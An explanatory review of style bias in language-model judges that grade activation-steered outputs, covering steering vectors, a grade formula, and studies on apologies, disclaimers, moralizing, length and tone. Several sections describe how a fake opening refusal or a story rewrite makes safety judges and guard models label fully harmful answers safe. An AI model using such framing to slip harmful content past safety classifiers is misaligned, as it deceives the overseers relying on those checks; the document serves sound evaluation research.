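# Style bias when language models grade steered outputs for ethics and harmlessness

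## How can a change of wording look like a moral improvement?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model writes, researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal state, and the text shifts toward some trait such as honesty or altruism. To find out whether the shift was an improvement, they have to grade a large number of answers, often many thousands, and they usually give that job to a second language model, called a judge.

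A steering vector can change the wording of an answer as well as what the answer recommends. A steered model might give the same advice as before but add an apology at the start and a remark about compassion at the end. If the judge grades that answer higher, the model will seem to have become more ethical when only its wording has changed.

### How steering works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, called the token's activations. The simplest way to make a steering vector is to compare the activations from two sets of texts, one that shows a trait and one that lacks it.

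Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, followed this recipe to get a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model. They had another model write 50 moral dilemmas about such things as charitable giving and helping coworkers. They combined each dilemma with five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it, which made 500 prompts. For every response they recorded the activations at each layer and averaged them over the tokens of the response. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then rated each response from 0 to 100 for altruism, and they kept only the pairs in which the altruistic response scored at least 50 and its opposite scored below 50. The steering vector is the average of the first group minus the average of the second:

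v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

Here h₊ stands for the activations of the altruistic responses and h₋ for those of the others. To steer, the researchers pick one layer (layer 20 of 28 in this case) and change the activations there as the model writes:

h becomes h + αv

α is the steering strength. At zero nothing changes, and a negative value pushes away from the trait. Large values damage the text. Sun and Zhang tried strengths from −5 to 5 but did most of their analysis between −3 and 3, because beyond that range the responses grew less varied, the stated reasoning sometimes did not match the final choice, and the model occasionally switched between English and Chinese.

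There are many other ways to find a steering direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) trained a simple classifier to tell honest from dishonest responses by their activations and used the direction it learned, which was close to the difference between the two groups' average activations.

Subtracting one average from the other removes what the two sets of texts have in common and keeps their differences, including differences in wording. If the altruistic responses also tend to be warmer or to use more moral vocabulary, v will contain some warmth and some moral vocabulary, and the subtraction does not separate these from altruism. The word counts in Sun and Zhang's games are consistent with this. At a strength of 3, the word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per response on average, against 0.02 times without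 steering. The model's choices also became more generous, so the vector changed more than the vocabulary, but in some of the games the judge's ratings rose more than the choices did.

In this study, the judge's ratings also determined which pairs were averaged to build the vector. Sun and Zhang note that this could be circular. A judge that wrongly rates warm wording as altruistic could first select warm examples and later give high scores to the warm text that the resulting vector produces.

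### How judges grade the results

Judges commonly grade by rating an output on a scale, giving it a label such as safe or unsafe, or choosing between two outputs.

Steering work probably uses ratings most often, and the standard example is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares steering methods on 500 concepts. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives each steered output separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for whether the concept is present, whether the text relates to the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which a low rating pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the overall score zero.

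In AxBench, the judge's scores also determine how strongly to steer. For each concept, Wu and colleagues try 14 steering strengths on half of the test instructions, choose the one with the best overall score, and report its results on the other half. This guards against choosing a strength that scored well by luck, but not against a judge that responds to wording. The same judge scores both halves, so a bias toward certain wording can affect both which strength is chosen and the grade at that strength.

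AxBench's concepts are mostly topics or features of text, such as references to rental services. AxBench instructs its judge to check whether the concept is present, "without regard for grammar or logical coherence". That is reasonable for a topic, because a response that talks about rental services does contain the concept. But a response can talk about honesty at length and then recommend a lie. A researcher who uses the same kind of question for ethics may end up measuring how much the model talks about ethics.

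Safety tests more often use labels. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics, and applied it to 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning for comparison. SteerScope keeps AxBench's three 0–2 ratings and adds, among other tests, two that depend on labels. A judge based on Llama-3.1-8B labels each answer to a harmful request as safe or unsafe, and labels which answers to harmless requests are refusals. Yang and colleagues then compare the rates of unsafe answers and needless refusals with those of the same model without steering.

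Choices between two outputs tend to serve as a check on ratings. Herbster and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B toward honesty and toward compassion, and their main measure was a 0–100 rating. They worried that the ranking of steering strengths might be an artifact of the rating scale, so they also ran a tournament in which the judge saw two responses to the same prompt and picked the better one. The tournament confirmed the ranking. But the same judge did both jobs, so if it has a weakness for certain wording, that weakness would affect the ratings and the tournament alike. (A "win rate" in a steering paper does not always come from direct choices. AxBench's win rates come from comparing the ratings of two methods.)

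### Style and verdict

An answer to a moral question has a verdict and a style. The verdict is the answer or choice itself, such as "do not lie" or "give 40 dollars". Style is wording that can change while the verdict, the facts and the help given stay the same. Moralizing is a kind of style that matters especially for ethics. It means adding moral commentary without changing what the answer gives or decides.

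Suppose Sam skipped work to go to a concert and claimed to be ill. The manager asks you whether Sam was really ill, and Sam wants you to say yes. Here are four answers a model might give.

| Verdict | Plain wording | Moralizing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Do not lie | "Don't back up the story. Tell Sam you won't lie to the manager." | "This is a painful situation, and honesty, loyalty and respect for everyone involved matter deeply. Don't back up the story. Tell Sam you won't lie to the manager." |
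| Lie | "Back up the story. Tell the manager Sam was ill." | "This is a painful situation, and honesty, loyalty and respect for everyone involved matter deeply. Back up the story. Tell the manager Sam was ill." |

The moralizing sentence is identical in both rows and favours neither verdict, so a judge that grades only the verdict should give the two answers in each row the same grade. If a judge grades the moralizing version higher, the size of the gap shows how sensitive it is to that sentence. This is a concern for a steering study when steering moves a model from left to right along the bottom row, because its grade may go up even though it still recommends the lie.

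### Why comparing before and after does not remove the problem

A simple formula makes the problem precise. Write the grade of an answer as

S = c + b·z + noise

where c is the moral content (what a perfect grader of content alone would award), z is the amount of some style feature, say the number of moralizing sentences, and b is the judge's style sensitivity, the number of points it adds for each unit of z. The noise is whatever varies by chance from one grading to the next.

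Steering studies compare grades with and without the steering vector. Using Δ for "after minus before", and averaging over enough answers that the noise is negligible, the measured effect is

ΔS = Δc + b·Δz

The subtraction removes some kinds of bias. If the judge adds the same number of points to every answer, those points appear in both averages and cancel. Style bias also cancels if steering leaves style unchanged, because Δz is then zero and b·z is the same before and after, however large b is. In that case, even a judge that strongly favors moralizing could measure the effect of steering correctly. This is why comparing with the unsteered model, as SteerScope does, is good practice.

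If steering changes the style, Δz is no longer zero and the term b·Δz stays in the result. Suppose a judge rates answers from 0 to 100 and adds 4 points for each moralizing sentence, so b = 4. Before steering, the average answer has content worth 50 points and one moralizing sentence, so it gets 50 + 4 × 1 = 54. After steering, the content is worth 54 points and there are three moralizing sentences, so the grade is 54 + 4 × 3 = 66. The grade rises by 12 points, 4 from content and 8 from style, so someone who looked only at the grades would report an improvement three times its real size.

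The error can go the other way. Suppose a different judge takes off 4 points for each moralizing sentence. It grades the same answers at 46 before steering and 42 after, so a real improvement looks like a decline. A judge with b = 0 correctly finds a 4-point improvement however much the style changes. To show that a grade is wrong, one therefore has to know that steering changed the style, that the judge responds to that change, and in which direction.

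The same thing can happen with labels if steering changes the judge's error rates. Fiedler (2026) sets out the arithmetic in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The share of answers a judge passes is made up of good answers it passes correctly and bad answers it passes by mistake. If steering leaves the error rates unchanged and the judge does better than chance, a comparison before and after will understate the true change but get its direction right. If steering changes the phrasing so that the judge misses more of the bad answers, the share that passes will rise even when the answers are no better.

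Fiedler's test is only an analogy for steering, because it compared the correctness of exam answers from two different models. On biology questions, both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. A statistical correction that assumed the judges' error rates were the same for both models then gave an apparently confident result in favour of the less accurate model.

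### Why more data does not help

It is tempting to think that with enough grades one could estimate b and subtract the style term. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that for judges that choose between pairs of answers this is impossible from the choices alone, if each answer comes in a single style. In the notation used here the reason takes one line. Pick any number d, raise the content of every answer by d·z, and lower the style sensitivity by d. The predicted grade is

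(c + d·z) + (b − d)·z = c + b·z

which is what it was before. So one account on which the judge is heavily biased and another on which the stylish answers really are better predict exactly the same choices. Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of comparisons by real judges. Every value of the bias coefficient fitted the data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

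Correcting for style assumes that good content and the style feature are unrelated across the answers. Xu and colleagues found that the correction helps when this is roughly true and does harm when the two are correlated strongly enough. The assumption looks risky for steered outputs. If a vector improves the verdicts and also adds moralizing, good content and moralizing will be correlated, and the correction will subtract some of the real improvement.

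We can instead estimate b by showing the judge the same content in two styles, as in each row of the table about Sam. Since c is the same within a row, any systematic difference between the two grades must be b·Δz. The estimate holds only for the judge that supplied the grades. Among the fifteen judges that Xu and colleagues tested, several cheap ones strongly favoured elaborate answers, but the frontier models did not.

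### What the formula leaves out

The formula simplifies by treating content and style as separate amounts that add up. A moralizing sentence might greatly raise the score of an answer whose verdict is debatable but do nothing for one that is plainly monstrous. It might even lower the score of an answer that praises honesty and then recommends a lie, if the judge detects the contradiction. In such cases b depends on c, so a value measured on mild dilemmas may not apply to severe ones.

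A more basic problem is that some wording is content. A refusal differs from an ordinary answer in tone and layout, but it also withholds help, so c and z change together. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of how language model evaluations fail, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that judges' formatting preferences can distort safety scores because models often format refusals differently from answers that comply. Warnings can also carry content. "Please remember to use medicines responsibly" tells the reader almost nothing, but "Do not take this with alcohol" tells them something they may need to know, so it is reasonable for a judge to give extra points for it.

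Whether a change of wording is a moral improvement also depends on the trait. Each of Herbster and colleagues' honesty scenarios specifies what the model has to disclose, for instance that it missed a security flaw in a code review, so a judge can check the answer against that fact however it is phrased. Their compassion scenarios are messages from people in emotional difficulty. A warm tone is arguably a large part of what these people need, so a judge that rewards it may be measuring the right thing.

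## Do judges reward apologies, disclaimers and moralizing?

Some judges do, but the effect depends heavily on the judge and the exact content of the added text. Researchers have tested this by adding a sentence or two to finished answers, mostly by asking the judge whether an answer to a harmful request is unsafe or which of two answers is safer. An opening sentence that apologizes and declines can have a large effect, even when the complete harmful answer follows. Disclaimers and ethical remarks that add no new claim have had small effects, and a moral admonition at the end of an answer made some judges stricter.

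### Apologies in side-by-side comparisons

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 judges from five model families, with at least one larger and one smaller model from each. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts on five sensitive topics, including misinformation, self-harm and toxic speech. The researchers collected answers from five language models and grouped them into 2,303 pairs. Each judge saw two answers to the same prompt and picked the safer one or called a tie.

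The study tested five changes. Three added fixed text to an answer: an apology at the start, a made-up authoritative source, or a friendly closing offer to help with something else. The fourth rewrote the answer at greater length, and the fifth only swapped the order in which the judge saw the two answers.

In the example that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant print, the "apology" also includes a statement that the model cannot respond to the request, yet the whole original answer follows. The judges may therefore have been responding to an apparent refusal as much as to a polite tone.

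The first test compares each answer with a copy that differs only in its apologetic opening sentence, so the judge should call a tie. The score is a net preference, calculated as the percentage of comparisons the copy wins minus the percentage the original wins, averaged over both orders of presentation. It ranges from −100, when the judge always picks the original, to 100, when it always picks the apologetic copy. A score of zero means that the judge called ties or that its mistakes cancelled out.

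The second test is closer to ordinary use. The judge compares answers from two different models, which gives each model a win rate. The researchers then add the apology to every answer from one model and measure how many percentage points its win rate changes. They repeat this for each model and average the results.

| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Shift in win rate when one model apologizes (points) |
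|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The figure of 97 means that GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apology very consistently, but it doesn't measure how strongly. In the notation of the previous section, two copies of one answer have the same content c, so the apologetic copy wins whenever the bonus b·z is larger than the noise. A judge that valued the apology at one point out of a hundred could still choose it nearly every time. In the second test the answers differ in content, and the apology changes the winner only where the other answer's lead is smaller than the bonus. That happened often enough to move GPT-4 Turbo's win rates by 15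 points, and most other judges' by less.

Which of the two tests resembles a steering study depends on what the steering changes. If it changes the recommendations as well as the phrasing, the second test is the better guide, though its figures are probably too high, because a steering vector is unlikely to add an apology to every answer. But weak steering may leave most recommendations unchanged and alter only some of the phrasing. The steered and unsteered answers are then nearly identical, and a judge choosing between them, as in the tournament that Herbster and colleagues ran, faces something like the first test.

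Chance variation does not explain the larger shifts. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran the same comparisons again, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its choices, the most of any judge, but no judge's win rates moved by more than 0.6 points. Nor had the judges lacked guidance. Their instructions included a worked example in which one answer was a rewording of the other and the correct response was a tie. (In the other worked example, the winner was an answer that condemned what the user had asked about. That might encourage a judge to reward moral condemnation, although there the condemnation was the answer's actual position and not decoration.)

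The results do not support the idea that judges reward anything that sounds responsible. Command R penalized the apology, so it would rate a model that apologized more as less safe. Made-up sources mostly counted against an answer, lowering net preference by as much as 48 points when Command R was the judge. The friendly closing offer changed win rates by at most 2 points, even though it is common after refusals and a judge might have learned to associate it with safety. Longer rewrites also had little effect. For several judges, the order of the two answers mattered more than the apology, with shifts of up to 29 points.

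Larger models were not reliably less biased. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o favoured the apologetic copy more than GPT-4o mini did, but the smaller Claude model was more sensitive than the larger one in both tests.

### Disclaimers and moral comments around a fixed answer

The apology in that study also declines the request, so it cannot show the effect of tone alone. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, separated tone from refusal. They took 600 stored replies to harmful requests, 300 that complied and 300 that refused, and added one of nine fixed passages before or after each reply without changing the reply itself. They used six of the passages to make the harmful replies sound safer and three to make the refusals sound more dangerous.

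Eight judges labelled every version as safe or unsafe. One was a baseline, a simple program that looks for refusal phrases. GPT-4o-mini was used as two of the judges, with a different set of grading instructions for each. The others were DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen-Plus, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The last two are "guard models", which are language models built to detect harmful content.

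The main measure is the flip rate, which is the share of a judge's originally correct labels that become wrong when the passage is added to the reply.

Some labels would have changed anyway, because a judge can label the same text differently on different occasions. To measure this noise floor, Zhou and colleagues had the judges label the original replies three times and counted how often the three labels were not all the same. The floor was 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 4.8% for DeepSeek. No passage flipped more than 3.5% of DeepSeek's labels, so its results are not evidence for or against an effect of style. They could not repeat the original replies for Llama Guard 4, so they estimated a floor of 0.3% from repeated labels of altered replies.

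They also sorted the passages by whether each makes a new claim. Some add only tone. These include disclaimers, remarks about having weighed the ethics, blocks of pretend reasoning about safety, and closing admonitions. Others add a claim that a reader could dispute, such as that the model will not help.

Pure tone flipped 2.1% of correct labels on GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% on Llama Guard 4. These rates are small, but they are four to five times the two judges' noise floor. On every other language-model judge, pure tone flipped 0.6% or less. The table gives flip rates in percent for individual passages on harmful replies. It omits DeepSeek, because of its noise, and GPT-4o-mini's second set of instructions.

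| Added to a harmful reply | GPT-4o-mini | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen-Plus | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening disclaimer | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Opening remark on ethics | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Pretend reasoning about safety | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Closing moral admonition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Opening refusal | 19.9 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
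| Noise floor | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Of the tone-only passages, the opening remark on ethics most resembles the moralizing sentence in the example about Sam, and it had the largest effect. The evidence that it makes GPT-4o-mini more lenient is weaker than the 4.8% figure makes it seem. With the remark added, the judge changed its label on 14 harmful replies from unsafe to safe, but on 5 from safe to unsafe. That difference could be due to chance, especially since nine passages were tested. But the judge had labeled each of those 14 replies the same way all three times it saw the original. So the remark clearly changes some of this judge's labels, and probably makes it somewhat more lenient.

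The closing admonition, by contrast, changed labels on harmful replies only from "safe" to the correct label. Llama Guard 4 had correctly labelled 277 of the 300 harmful replies without the admonition, and with it caught 16 of the 23 it had missed. GPT-4o-mini caught 7 more and Claude 5 more, but only Llama Guard 4's result is clearly more than chance after correcting for the number of tests. A disclaimer and the pretend reasoning also made Claude stricter. Each led it to catch 10 harmful replies it had missed, and neither made it miss any it had caught.

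The closing admonition describes the preceding information as dangerous, which may influence a judge whose task is to look for danger. If so, the result might not apply to every kind of moralizing, because a steered answer that ends with a sentence about compassion doesn't describe its own content as dangerous.

Position could matter too, since the remark on ethics comes before the reply and the admonition after it. Zhou and colleagues did not vary position or length separately from the wording, so we cannot tell from their data whether the same moral comment would be more persuasive at the start.

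Ending refusals with a lecture about how dangerous such requests are had no consistent effect on the judges' labels. Qwen-Plus corrected 9 labels on refusals it had first called unsafe. GPT-4o-mini with the second set of instructions made 6 new errors, which could be due to chance. The other judges stayed close to their noise floors.

Two people read 145 of the items, including 100 flips, to check that the flips were errors. They confirmed that 90 were. The other 10 were replies that the source benchmark had listed as refusals but that contained harmful material. The check is useful but not strong, because one reader was an author and the independent reader saw only 40 items.

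### Sentences that sound like refusals

The opening refusal in the table changed far more labels than any tone-only passage. It flipped 58 of GPT-4o-mini's 291 correct labels, or 19.9%, but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Both judges graded the same replies, so the difference must come from the judges.

It is debatable whether this counts as a style effect. The sentence tells the reader that the model is declining, and the rest of the reply shows that it is not. A judge that believes the sentence has made a mistake, but it is a mistake about a false statement and not about tone. The passage also presents the reply as hypothetical, so the refusal may not deserve all the credit. Even so, the judge's instructions had warned it about exactly this case: they said that a reply which first refuses and then supplies the harmful detail is unsafe. (A different set of instructions cut the flip rate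 to 1.7% on the same model.)

Asking the judge again does not help much. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three labels for each altered reply, the flip rate on GPT-4o-mini fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%, so most of the flips are a consistent bias rather than random variation. The passage also made the judge less stable, with its three labels disagreeing on 10% of the altered replies, compared with 0.5% of the originals.

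The flip rate also varied widely across replies. The passage flipped 39% of correct labels on replies from Vicuna-13B, an old open model, and 8% on replies from GPT-4. It flipped nearly half of the correct labels on disinformation and none of the 17 on malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges do best when the harmful content looks like code and worst when it is prose that a framing sentence can blend into. Answers to moral questions are nearly always prose. The groups are small, but the results fit the previous section's warning that style sensitivity can depend on content.

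Judges also have different weak points. Another claim-adding passage flipped 12.3% of correct labels on Llama Guard 4 and 1.0% on GPT-4o-mini. Testing a judge with one kind of sentence is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle another.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, took the apologetic refusal apart, which helps with the question that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's design left open. They tested nine guard models by inserting short sentences into harmful answers. On the most sensitive one, WildGuard, the results were as follows:

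| Sentence at the start of a harmful answer | Harmful answers that changed from "harmful" to "harmless" |
|---|---|
| Apology alone | 7% |
| Refusal without an apology | 21% |
| Apology and refusal | 38% |
| Any of three sentences that do not refuse | under 1% |

These percentages understate the effect in one respect, because they are shares of all the harmful answers, and WildGuard originally caught only about two thirds of those. Converted to flip rates as defined above, the 38% becomes about 56%, and the 7% for a bare apology becomes about 11%.

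So an apology has some effect by itself, but for this judge at least, most of the apparent reward for apologizing is a reward for appearing to decline. One of the three sentences in the last row mildly cautions that the topic involves safety considerations. It almost never made WildGuard more lenient, which agrees with the small effects of disclaimers in the other study.

Feng and colleagues suggest that WildGuard's training data explains its sensitivity to refusal phrases. The data included 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "harmless". This does not train a model to distinguish an answer that refuses from one that merely contains a refusal phrase. Two other guard models learned from more varied safe answers, and refusal phrases affected them hardly more than unrelated sentences did. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the training data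 is responsible. The explanation is still plausible, and Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest a similar one for general-purpose judges, which learn from text where apologies and safety go together because models usually apologize when they refuse unsafe requests.

This matters most for steering vectors that push toward harmlessness or refusal. At a moderate strength, such a vector might produce answers that begin by declining and then comply. Some judges would count many of these answers as safe, and so overstate how often the steering makes the model refuse. This error is less likely with a vector that adds only warmth or moral commentary.

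### Changing the style of the whole answer

Steering can change the style of a whole answer, which a fixed sentence added at the start or end does not imitate well. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half harmful and half harmless, in three styles: a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story. They then gave the rewritten answers to four safety judges. Human annotators also labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time.

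The story style had the largest effect. With it, HarmBench's classifier missed 12 more of the 50 harmful answers, raising its miss rate from 0.12 to 0.36. ShieldGemma missed 10 more and WildGuard missed 5 more, while Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer.

The same three judges also raised fewer false alarms on harmless answers in story form. HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged 7 of the 50, down from 11. So the story style seems to have made these judges more lenient in general, not only on harmful answers. Llama Guard 3 became stricter and raised 3 more false alarms.

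Lists had almost no effect, raising every judge's accuracy by only one or two answers in a hundred. The news style doubled the misses of HarmBench's classifier, from 6 to 12, but barely affected the other judges. The sample is too small for the smaller differences to mean much.

Rewriting an answer as a story is a less controlled change than adding fixed text. The rewriting model had instructions to keep all the information, but a story may still hide some of it or make it less specific. An annotator who only labels answers as harmful or not could give a detailed answer and a vaguer version the same label. Some of the judges' leniency toward stories might therefore be reasonable, although a rise of 0.24 seems too large for this alone to explain.

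### From safety labels to ethics ratings

The flip rates roughly indicate how much error to expect when a steering study counts safety labels. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are harmful, that GPT-4o-mini catches all of them, and that steering only adds the remark on ethics before every answer. At a flip rate of 4.8%, the reported share of harmful answers would fall from 40% to about 38%. If steering added the opening refusal instead, the share would fall to about 32%. Neither effect would easily explain a reported improvement of 20 points, but a change in tone alone could produce an improvement of 2 points.

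Ratings are harder to predict from these studies. A safe or unsafe label changes only when the wording moves the judge's assessment across a threshold, and most of Zhou and colleagues' harmful replies were far from it. GPT-4o-mini recognized 97% of them as harmful in their original form. The same remark on ethics might add five points to every rating on a 0–100 scale without changing any label, so a flip rate of zero does not show that the style sensitivity b is zero.

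In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small language model to paraphrase answers and checked whether this changed the labels from six guard models. When a guard model had scored the original as clearly safe, fewer than 1% of answers had a paraphrase that changed the label. When the original score was in the middle of the range, 24% to 83% did, depending on the guard model. (An answer counts here if any of its paraphrases changes the label, so these percentages are not comparable with the flip rates above.) They also give an example of two refusals with much the same meaning. The one with an apology got a safety score of 0.98, and the one without got 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The second also mentions unsafe conversations, so the missing apology may not explain the lower score.

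Answers to moral dilemmas are probably less clear-cut than answers to openly harmful requests, and a larger share of them may fall in this middle range. Wording may therefore matter more in ethics grading than in Zhou and colleagues' results. This is an inference, because none of these experiments adds moral commentary to moral advice and asks a judge how ethical the advice is. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports the nearest result on moral argument, from a small model trained on its own grades of its moral arguments. The grades favoured words like "must" and "should" more than any other feature of wording, while the model's accuracy at picking the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

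### Newer and stronger judges

The judges in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study date from 2023 and 2024, and few people would choose them now. Zhou and colleagues used newer judges, but apart from the two guard models, these were small or mid-sized models from each developer's range, which the researchers chose because of cost. GPT-4o-mini, the most sensitive of these, remains relevant to steering mainly because AxBench used it.

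No published test seems to give a current frontier judge the same answers with and without apologies, disclaimers or moral comments. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Goldfarb-Tarrant co-wrote, comes closest in its choice of models, with 13 judges that include GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It examined whether judges use background information and follow unusual definitions of safety, but did not repeat the earlier experiment with added wording.

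Some indirect evidence suggests that stronger judges are less easily swayed, as Xu and colleagues found with elaborate answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judges sort the same 900 replies to harmful requests into refusals, evasions, compliant answers and gibberish. Claude Opus 5 classed 22% of the replies as compliant, while Llama-3.1-8B classed only 1% that way.

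Much of the gap came from replies written as fiction or history, which the small judges tended to label evasive. A reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 26 of the fictional replies compliant. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B labelled none of these compliant, while gpt-oss-20b labelled all 26 compliant. Human labellers found more compliance in a sample than the reference judge did, so the small judges are probably wrong. This resembles the leniency toward stories that Eiras and colleagues measured.

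However, size is not a dependable guide, since Llama-3.3-70B, a fairly large model, agreed on only 2 of the 26. The grading instructions also contributed to the result, because they described deflection into fiction as a form of evasion. Bin Safi did not change the form of replies while keeping their content fixed, so the comparison shows which judges differ but not how much of the difference is due to style.

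A steering study that relies on a frontier judge therefore has no existing measurement to cite of how apologies or moralizing affect that judge's scores. The researchers would have to measure this on their own answers, with their own grading instructions. That need not be expensive, since Zhou and colleagues spent less than ten dollars on their whole experiment, although a frontier judge would cost more.

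## Do judges reward length, warmth and firm wording?

Researchers have tested length the most, and their findings conflict. Some judges, mostly old or small ones, favour longer answers when asked to pick the better answer. When asked to pick the safer one, judges hardly react to length, and when they do, they usually prefer the shorter version. There is little evidence on warmth. The main tests added emotion to answers about maths and science, and judges mostly marked those answers down. For firm wording, one study of moral arguments found that a judge's grades rose with words such as "must" and "should", but its design cannot show that these words caused the higher grades.

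### Length

The claim that judges favour long answers goes back at least to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2. All three correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical.

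Length mattered much less in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety comparisons. Rewording answers at greater length without changing their meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points with any judge. When judges compared an answer directly with its longer version, seven of the eleven preferred the original on balance. Net preference for the longer version ranged from −25, from GPT-4 Turbo, to 8.

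The judges' preference for shorter answers may be partly justified. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's printed example, the request is for tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The original answer calls the evidence "clear", while the longer version calls it "irrefutable" and adds that the skies are "being tainted". The longer version is more forceful misinformation, so a judge could reasonably call it less safe. Command R wrote the longer versions and was also one of the judges, so its slight preference for them might be a preference for its own writing.

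To explain why the two studies disagree, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that the longer answers in earlier tests may also have been better, since they tended to give more information. That is a good explanation for ordinary comparisons, but it does not fit the list test. The added list was supposed to contain nothing new, and repeating five points makes an answer worse, if anything.

The question the judge had to answer more likely explains the result of the list test. Zheng and colleagues asked which answer was better overall, and a careless judge can mistake ten points for more thorough help, but extra points don't indicate that an answer is safer. The kind of lengthening also differed, since a repeated list looks like added material in a way that a wordier sentence doesn't.

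Results on two similar small models support this explanation over the idea that newer judges no longer have the problem. In the safety comparisons, Llama 3 8B had almost no preference for length (a net preference of 1). *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested its close successor, Llama-3.1-8B, on general questions about which answer was better. When another model rewrote the worse answer at about twice the length, the judge's error rate rose from 24.9% to 58.5%. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 34.7% to 65.7%.

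Lai and colleagues then cut the long answers back to about their original length, and the error rates fell to 24.6% and 29.9%. So the effect came from the extra text, not from a change of wording near the start. But the cut removed the extra text's content as well as its length, so this test cannot separate their effects. Answers that break off halfway also look worse, which is probably why Mistral made fewer errors on them than on the originals.

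Stronger judges did better on a similar test. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, a set of tests for twelve judge biases. For the length test, a model padded the worse of two answers to a maths or science question. This changed 2% of choices by GPT-4o, 5% by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12% by Qwen2-72B, an open model. Repeating the original comparison changed less than 1% of each judge's choices. The judges were instructed to ignore length, so the effect might be larger in a study that does not mention it.

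Letting a judge reason before it answers seems to help. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, as a judge with and without a written reasoning step. After they padded the worse answer, the judge kept its original choice 73.9% of the time without reasoning and 83.5% with it. The gain probably extends beyond length, because the reasoning judge was also more consistent, on average, in each of the other bias tests, including one that only swapped the order of the answers.

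Jayarao and colleagues did not run the padding test on safety questions. On ordinary safety comparisons, reasoning raised this judge's accuracy only from 84.2% to 87.7%, while detailed grading instructions written for safety raised it to 95.3%. Reasoning therefore helps safety grading less than one might expect from the padding result.

None of these tests used moral advice. The nearest evidence comes from De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, whose small model graded its own moral arguments. Among eight arguments for the same prompt, an argument one standard deviation longer than average scored 0.30 standard deviations higher. This is only an association, because the researchers did not lengthen any argument while keeping its content fixed. The grading criteria included whether an argument rebuts expected objections, which takes space, so the model may have preferred longer arguments partly because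 they were better.

In a steering study, the wording of the judge's question seems to matter more than the length of the answers. If a judge labels answers safe or unsafe, a steering vector that makes them wordier will probably not change the labels much. Length bias is a greater risk when a small judge rates how thoughtful or ethically sophisticated an answer is, because it can then rate longer answers as deeper.

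### Warmth

CALM also tests the effect of emotional tone. For each question, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers that both reached the right result, one clearer and more coherent than the other. It then rewrote either the better or the worse answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The table shows how often this changed the judge's choice, in percent.

| Tone | GPT-4o, better answer rewritten | GPT-4o, worse answer rewritten | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, better answer rewritten | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worse answer rewritten |
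|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 27 | 3 | 39 | 2 |
| Sad | 66 | 2 | 74 | 3 |
| Angry | 76 | 1 | 74 | 3 |
| Fearful | 65 | 1 | 74 | 3 |

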